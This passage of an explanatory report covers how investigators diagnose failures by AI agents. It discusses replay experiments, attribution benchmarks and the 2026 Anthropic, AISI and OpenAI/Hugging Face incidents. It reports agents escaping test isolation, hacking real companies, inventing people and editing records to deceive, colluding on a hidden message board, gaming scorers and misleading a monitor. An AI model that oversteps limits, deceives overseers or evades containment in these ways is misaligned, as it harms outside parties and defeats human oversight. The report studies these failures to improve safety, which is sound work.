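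An investigator who wants a copy of the agent to find the mistake in a log might do better to present the log as another agent's work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment in which researchers moved identical false statements from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then explicitly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

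### Replaying the run with one fact changed

Copies of the agent are more useful when investigators watch what they do. In a replay experiment, engineers restore the agent and its surroundings to a recorded moment, change one fact and let the agent continue. AISI did this in 2026 after an incident with a Claude model.

At PocketOS, a replay could help investigators decide between the two cognitive errors in the table. Engineers would restore a copy of the system, with dummy data, to its state just before the deletion. They would run the agent 100 times, then another 100 times with the volume clearly labelled as live. If deletions fell from 40 to two, the agent had probably misread the volume. If they fell only to 38, it was probably willing to delete live data.

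Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about which part of an agent's history caused its behaviour should have evidence of this kind. Someone who only reads finished logs can't separate the causes of a failure from things that merely accompany it. For example, one well-known set of categories for agent failures includes failure to verify work, which also appeared frequently in successful runs. An investigator who found an unchecked step in a failed run might blame the failure on an omission that usually does no harm.

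They describe four kinds of change to the history: correcting an earlier error, attributing the same words to a different source, replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. An edited history also has to match the agent's environment. If an engineer removes the record of a deletion from the log but leaves the data missing, the agent faces a situation that could not have occurred.

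Restarting a task from the beginning reproduces a failure less reliably than replaying part of the recorded run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents. The same failure occurred 68 per cent of the time when they restarted the task, and 81 per cent of the time when they fed the agents the recorded responses up to a chosen point and let them continue from there. A manager who adds a rule, reruns the task once and doesn't see the old failure has therefore learned little about whether the rule worked. Full reruns also completed at most 7 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, so most of those that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way.

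A replay can also look more accurate than it is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and restored each one several times. Copies restored from the same point always agreed, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in all cases, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed list of actions with no model choosing them, so it doesn't show how far such errors would change an agent's behaviour. Even so, before relying on a replay, engineers should replay the run with nothing changed and compare it with the original.

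### Looking inside the model

Investigators with access to a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used activations to detect failed runs by a simulated customer-service agent. They averaged the activations from successful runs and measured how far each new run's activations were from that average.

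The activation method rated the failed run as more unusual in about 79 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of one failed and one successful run, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using transcript length instead gave 64 per cent, and comparing the wording gave 55. A language model acting as judge labelled 99 per cent of the runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance. The activation method's score fell to 62 per cent for failures that left no error message.

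Such a method works better for choosing which runs to examine than for reaching a verdict. Suppose one run in 100 fails, and the detector flags half of the failures and a tenth of the successes. In 10,000 runs it would flag 50 failures and 990 successes, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. Investigators also can't tell from an unusual activation what the agent misunderstood. More advanced methods are meant to show this, but *Loss of Oversight* describes them as not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. If a model's weights are private, only the developer and those it gives access can apply any of these methods.

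### Can anyone find the decisive step?

Researchers have tried to automate part of the investigation by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking it to name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) created an early benchmark for this using logs from 127 teams of agents. At best, the methods in that study found the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2 per cent, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

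Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but finding the decisive error in a long log is still difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures in which that error typically came 48 steps before the end. The best existing method they tested found the exact step 13.2 per cent of the time, and their own method found it 24.1 per cent.

These tests mark answers against labels that people gave the logs, and the labellers often disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 logs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. When the researchers sampled several answers from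 each model and compared them with all the experts' answers, the models did much better than earlier tests had suggested.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids disagreement over the cause by using deliberately created failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The cause is certain because the researchers inserted it. The benchmark can measure how well a model finds a single cause, but not how many natural failures have one.

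Naagarajan and Streif replayed natural failures to look for decisive steps, which they defined as actions after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 per cent, had such a step. In most of the others, the agent simply stopped too early. By convention, researchers label the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end, so always choosing the last step, without examining the failure, was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time. On the failures that replay could confirm, this rule did little better than chance. By their definition, the deletion was a decisive step in the PocketOS incident, but that was already known on the first day.

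### Judging a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis's benchmark, released in October 2026, dispenses with labels. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and a program checks the result. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers select failures that recur. The agent must fail at least two of three fresh attempts, and must rarely succeed when they restart the recorded run.
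2. A second model reads the whole failed run, knowing only that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action.
3. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues alone, five times.
5. As a placebo, the program repeats the agent's original action at the same step, and the agent again continues five times.

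The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent then succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

They tested 13 models on 62 failures. The highest scorer, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32.3. The ranking means little, because no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. The gains across all models are more informative, because they show that a single well-chosen action could often rescue a run that would otherwise almost always fail.

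Different diagnoses of the same failure can succeed. In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

| Models | Step | Replacement action | Success after it | Success after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 43 | Send a corrected email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
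| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Looking up an order at step 34 and correcting the email at step 43 both helped, so neither was the only place to intervene. The diagnosis at step 42 made matters worse, and a reviewer who read it without testing it might have missed this.

The results also suggest that an agent's oversights are easier to repair than its misunderstandings. In tasks that put vital information in images, replacements raised success by an average of 50.2 points when the agent had never opened the images, often just by making it look at them. The gain was 27.6 points when the agent had opened them and still failed. This difference gives some practical support to the distinction between observation and understanding in Ezell and colleagues' framework.

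Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from preventing it. In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs fell from 45.2 points as an investigator to 30.6 as a live supervisor. The drop may be specific to that model, since the three others that did both jobs showed no clear difference, but it resembles the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found in people.

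The benchmark covers one simulated shop, and 41 of its 62 failures came from the same small model. The failures were also unintentional mistakes in office work, which may have little in common with incidents in which an agent breaks into another company's systems.

### Is there a single root cause?

These results give little support to the idea that each failure has a single root cause. Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective repair from a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would repair the failure. For five of the 62 failures, no model produced an effective one-action repair. Some of those may have involved several independent mistakes, or an effective repair may have existed that no model produced.

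The results do support the more modest claim that changing one thing is often sufficient. But as with controls, several changes can each pass the counterfactual test. Suppose the PocketOS agent deleted the volume in 40 of 100 replays. It might do so in only four with a clear label on the volume, two with a different model, and none with a token that cannot delete volumes. The label would have prevented 90 per cent of the deletions, the different model 95 per cent, and the token all of them. These figures add up to 285 per cent, so they can't be shares of the blame. The agent's judgment could account for nearly all the deletions in such an experiment, and so could the token's permissions.

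## What changed when Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute re-examined their incidents?

Outsiders can't replay the PocketOS deletion without the agent's trace, but Anthropic and AISI had full records of their own incidents from 2026, and each investigated them twice. Each published a report within about a week of discovering the events, dealing mostly with missing controls, and then spent weeks studying how the agents had reasoned. Comparing the two rounds is the closest available check on what an investigation of controls leaves out.

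This comparison is a rough check. The later investigations had more time and data as well as a different question, so their findings can't be attributed to the question alone. The early reports also weren't pure checklists, since both discussed what the agents seemed to believe.

### Anthropic's July report

The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information in a simulated network and ask the agent to break in and find it. These exercises measure how much damage a model could do by hacking, so testers switch off the filters that normally block such work. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later.

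Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
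- An internal research model could not reach its target, searched the internet for alternatives and broke into a company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In each case, Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

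Most of the proposed fixes would fit in a control table. Anthropic said it would secure its whole testing process, monitor transcripts continuously and check outside suppliers more rigorously. It also thought it might have prevented the incidents by checking every internet connection beforehand or telling the models which systems were off limits. The only fix aimed at the model was more training, which Anthropic promised because Mythos 5 had gone to such lengths to publish its package.

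Anthropic also saw grounds for cautious optimism. The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop unprompted, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The company warned, however, that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. It also reports that much of the control work was done. A new monitor could block an attempt to leave a test environment before the action ran, and high-risk tests had moved to stronger isolation. Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise had a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").

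### What the September assessment found

On 9 September, Anthropic published a full alignment assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. Its first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish the task and tried to quit. The quit command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also kept looking for other routes and eventually broke into an outsider's machine. A working quit command might have prevented this incident, although people would think to list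 one as a control only if they had considered what an agent does with an impossible task.

Anthropic named the two alignment problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is already doing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when that could cause harm). It also withdrew its July claim that the models had believed the targets were simulated, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

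Mythos 5's stated beliefs depended on how researchers asked about them. The researchers paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might harm anyone. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally, but in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

To measure the bias, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the replies it had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the replies as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its steps during the incident. This gap probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement, if believed, was a good reason to require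 more evidence that a system was real.

Researchers also ran replay experiments on each model, which are more convincing because they kept the earlier context.

| Model | Change | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said so, or said it might be, in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside the test in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
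| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% if the reminder came immediately before, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped in 5.5% |
| Research model | Permission to abandon the task without penalty, after its target went down | It abandoned the task every time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
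| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted |

These results suggest a different fix for each model. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed the exercise's organisers had arranged the company's involvement. A label saying "live system" would therefore have had little effect, while a notice about permission had a large one. The research model mostly needed a way to get out of the task. Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the three, because evidence that changed what it wrote changed what it did only when the evidence was unmistakable. The July report attributed all three incidents to the same open connection and did not show these differences.

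The replays also undermined the hopeful sign from July. If the research model stops in only about one in 18 replays, its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic notes that the replays covered only ten actions, so a model with a small, independent chance of stopping at each step would probably stop in a longer run. But if its decisions are closely linked, it might never stop.

### Testing other models and looking for a cause

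A handful of transcripts can't show how common a behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another model, acting as an auditor, played the role of the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving somebody or breaking into an outside system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rate was much lower for two newer models, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

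Those rates are high partly because the auditor was looking for harmful behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also said that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The newer models' improvement is also measured against an unusually bad predecessor. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older, scored 21 and 22 per cent in the same test.

The problem also occurred outside hacking exercises. When Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing a test environment's boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

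Anthropic then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in a few per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, but they became less common as training went on. If training had simply rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common.

It did find one decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The second version's training left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

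Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of the model with a wider range of alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Staff had weak evidence that the exercises helped and some evidence that they made the model lazy, and the product was more usable without them. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how safe practices wear away, and it is the kind of information missing from Anthropic's row in the CAST table for PocketOS. An investigator who stopped at the misconfigured connection would have had no reason to ask about it.

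### AISI's two investigations

In AISI's incident, unlike Anthropic's, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

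In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

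AISI gave more weight to the agent's conduct than Anthropic had in July. It named the agent's persistence as a cause, along with the open connection, the lack of purpose-built monitoring and the lack of any instruction not to target outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to think that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI noted that this could not fully explain the behavior, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way with the right instructions. AISI left open whether the agent had understood that its targets were real.

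The promised fixes were still all controls: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and better-designed tests, including checks that each task had a permitted solution. AISI also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the three changes and could resume most of its testing. It published its findings on the agent's reasoning three weeks later, so it did not have to wait for an explanation before making the fixes.

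The later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

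With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. A clear prohibition therefore worked far better than added facts, which supports Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions.

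The model's answers show what it can conclude when asked about harm, but not necessarily what it had concluded while working, because the question itself draws attention to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm a real person, but when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three.

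The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the person standing in the way must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested.

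Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a sign of "motivated reasoning", their term for biased reasoning, partly because every bad argument favoured continuing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real. Good arguments were available for that conclusion, so bad ones would mostly support the opposite. Their comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so a general lack of ability can't explain them.

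### Why did newer models do better?

AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. Its results for the four models below can be compared with Anthropic's.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

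Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst by a wide margin, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ about a hundredfold. Anthropic counted steps such as faking an identity, while AISI's figures cover only the final stage of an attack, and the two used different simulations. A company could reassure or alarm readers by choosing which accurate figure to report. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because that model usually ran out of room for text before its test ended.

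A count of zero attempted attacks can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the main reason for holding back in its reasoning text was that practical obstacles stood in the way. Opus 5's main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Without those obstacles, GPT-5.5 might try to deliver an attack.

Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' improvement differently. In September, Anthropic credited better training, and its experiment with additional alignment exercises offers some support for that. Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure, because newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse on a real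 job.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's investigation both appeared on 23 October. The two groups had shared transcripts and findings but wrote their reports independently. Anthropic called its model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents. The two groups agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagreed about whether training or awareness explained its successors' better results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

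Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a comparison between generations of models, because the two versions it compared had the same starting point. To rule out test awareness, researchers would also need to know how often each version suspected it was being tested, and whether the difference in behaviour remained in runs where neither version suspected this.

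METR may help settle such questions, since Anthropic was judging its own product and AISI was judging its own test. Its agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts beyond those from the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR.

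### What came only from the second look

The early reports had already called for isolation, monitoring, clearer limits and stricter checks on tests. The actions in the table below depended on findings about how the agents reasoned.

| Corrective action | Finding behind it | Who, and how far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release on exercises with no permitted solution | Earlier testing had not revealed behaviour this severe | Anthropic: added to its standard tests |
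| Expand training that rewards stopping at a legitimate obstacle | Leaving out such training probably made Mythos 5 worse | Anthropic: under way |
| Make monitors harder to mislead with an agent's own justifications | Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one monitor that its actions were harmless | Anthropic: extra monitor running, full repair promised |
| Test whether models attack outsiders in simulated exercises | Several models from two developers did so | AISI: used on GPT-6 Astra before its release |
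| Treat misconduct as evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation | Models said this about real people, for bad reasons | AISI: a recommendation to other testers |

The two rounds overlap somewhat. In July, Anthropic had already promised more training but did not yet know what kind. In September, before the full investigation came out, AISI published results from its simulated test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

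The later work also tested some of the controls on the original list. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning. The newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. A control table that listed "monitoring: added" would not have distinguished between the two kinds of monitor.

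Telling an agent what is off limits also proved less dependable than it sounds. Anthropic had suggested in July that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet. In the replays, a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the recorded Mythos 5 run contained almost 1,900 actions. A limit stated at the start might work better than a late reminder, because the agent would not yet have committed to a plan. To find out, Anthropic would have to run whole exercises from the beginning.

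### Would isolation have been enough?

The best argument against this extra work is Anthropic's own belief that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly true, since isolation, like Railway's undo window, works whatever the model believes. The alignment work took longer, required access to the models and their training records, and ended without a full explanation. The July diagnosis was enough for a company that only wants to stop its hacking tests from reaching outsiders.

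Besides isolation, using a different model also passes the counterfactual test. When researchers restarted the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where the model committed to its plan, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Each replay covered only one turn, so the replays don't show what those models would have done over a whole run, but they do show that the harm depended on the model as well as the open connection.

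Isolation also can't be the general answer, because agents need connections to do useful work. AISI's agents and the agent at PocketOS both had connections for legitimate reasons. Mythos 5 tried to cross boundaries during ordinary software tasks, so a boundary has to hold every time. OpenAI's models had already escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic similarly concludes that the model should behave well when other layers fail.

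There is still no good evidence that the second round of repairs reduces harm. The newer models had improved before Anthropic began to track biased reasoning closely, so the investigation did not cause their lower rates. A fairer test would be to see whether models trained after September do better on exercises that their developers have not seen.

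## What did two investigations of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident explain?

The OpenAI disclosure that prompted Anthropic to search its own records was about ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards reduced, in isolated environments where agents should not have been able to reach the internet or one another.

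In July 2026, agents got around the isolation, organised themselves on an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some also falsified parts of their records to try to mislead the scoring program. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

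Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

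Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the safeguards that failed, the lessons for security and alignment, and a four-part plan of action. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, covers how the agents reasoned and cooperated. Together they explain a lot about missing controls, the agents' choices and the conditions OpenAI had created, but much less about the people who let the tests continue.

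### The repair of 5 July

The agents' isolation depended heavily on one service. OpenAI let agents install software from an internal repository, which could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many research jobs shared a single login for it. Agents found ways to go online through the repository and also used it to leave notes for one another. The limits on internet access and the separation between agents could both fail through this service, though an analyst might have counted them as two layers of protection.

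OpenAI discovered part of this problem before the attack. Agents used the repository so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and engineers investigating the crash found that agents had gained administrator access. Over the next two days, the engineers took the repository offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable route and told the supplier about the flaw. The repair worked against that route, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed on 6 July.

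OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were online again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the old board existed. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to another agent, had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind that model. The habit of communicating this way was therefore probably in the model's weights, so repairing the repository could not remove it.

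The engineers had found specific gaps, fixed them promptly and restarted work, and a worse incident followed within days. This is good evidence against closing a case once the known gaps are fixed. It is weaker evidence against controls in general, because the repair was narrow. After the attack, OpenAI removed the repository from that environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing network traffic. If it had done so on 5 July, the agents would very probably not have reached Hugging Face. For this reason, *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents*, a post published before the two reports, argues that the lesson about containment is as big as the lesson about alignment.

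### Why agents joined the attack

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But METR looked for such reasoning in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time and did not estimate how many of the 700 attackers had expressed it. A label saying that Hugging Face was a real company would probably have made little difference to the agents that expressed it, since they already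 knew that.

Some agents did set limits. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which had gained access to an email account, asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. These agents decided against the email even though they were already using a computer that others had broken into. They may have learned to avoid particular kinds of misconduct without learning to ask whether they should be using that computer at all.

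No agent tried to alert a human. METR found between three and six that considered it, and their reasons for deciding against it included that reporting was not their task and that they had no way to do it. Giving agents a channel for reporting problems would be a simple safeguard. But the agents that mentioned lacking a channel did not look for one, so it is unclear how often agents would use it.

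The two reports differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's solutions. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the right flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents developed this method within four hours. But they had read the test designers' paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR used software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate.

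OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents expected. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might therefore have prevented the break-in. They would have submitted the flags they already had, and OpenAI might have overestimated their ability. This disclosure would pass the counterfactual test for the attack, but the agents would still have cheated.

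### How agents influenced one another

METR's figures show that most agents on the board joined the attack, but not that the board persuaded them. Nearly all ran on copies of one model, and many had similar impossible tasks, so some might have attacked Hugging Face on their own if they had found a way in. METR also studied only agents that used the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched never appeared there.

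The agents' reasoning suggests that influence from other agents mattered too. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 25 had joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work, and 21 partly to help their peers. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others. OpenAI's summary describes an agent that paused because running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

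To separate persuasion from tendencies the agents already shared, researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents with internet access but no message board, and count how many attacked an outside company.

Blocking one agent may not be enough if others can copy what it has found. On 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack after one of them posted a working method on the board. Isolating agents from each other could therefore matter as much to OpenAI as keeping them offline.

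The agents had coordinators and a veto system. The refused email shows that a veto could work, but the system was not reliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when none did.

The coordinators were also organising the cheating. A company that deliberately sets up a team of agents could assign one to watch for misconduct, but OpenAI could not have done this for a team it did not mean to create.

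### The conditions OpenAI had created

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Time may explain part of this difference, because an agent stops once it solves its task, and one that cannot has longer to explore. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to use the board, and some agents had a far larger allowance than any customer can buy.

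METR reports that the test's designers think 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only the flag. The designers' estimate may be too high, but either way the test was a poor measure of the ability OpenAI wanted to assess.

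Training had similar faults. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file it needed left the first message asking others for help. OpenAI also found that training sometimes rewarded workarounds. One agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not inspect. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

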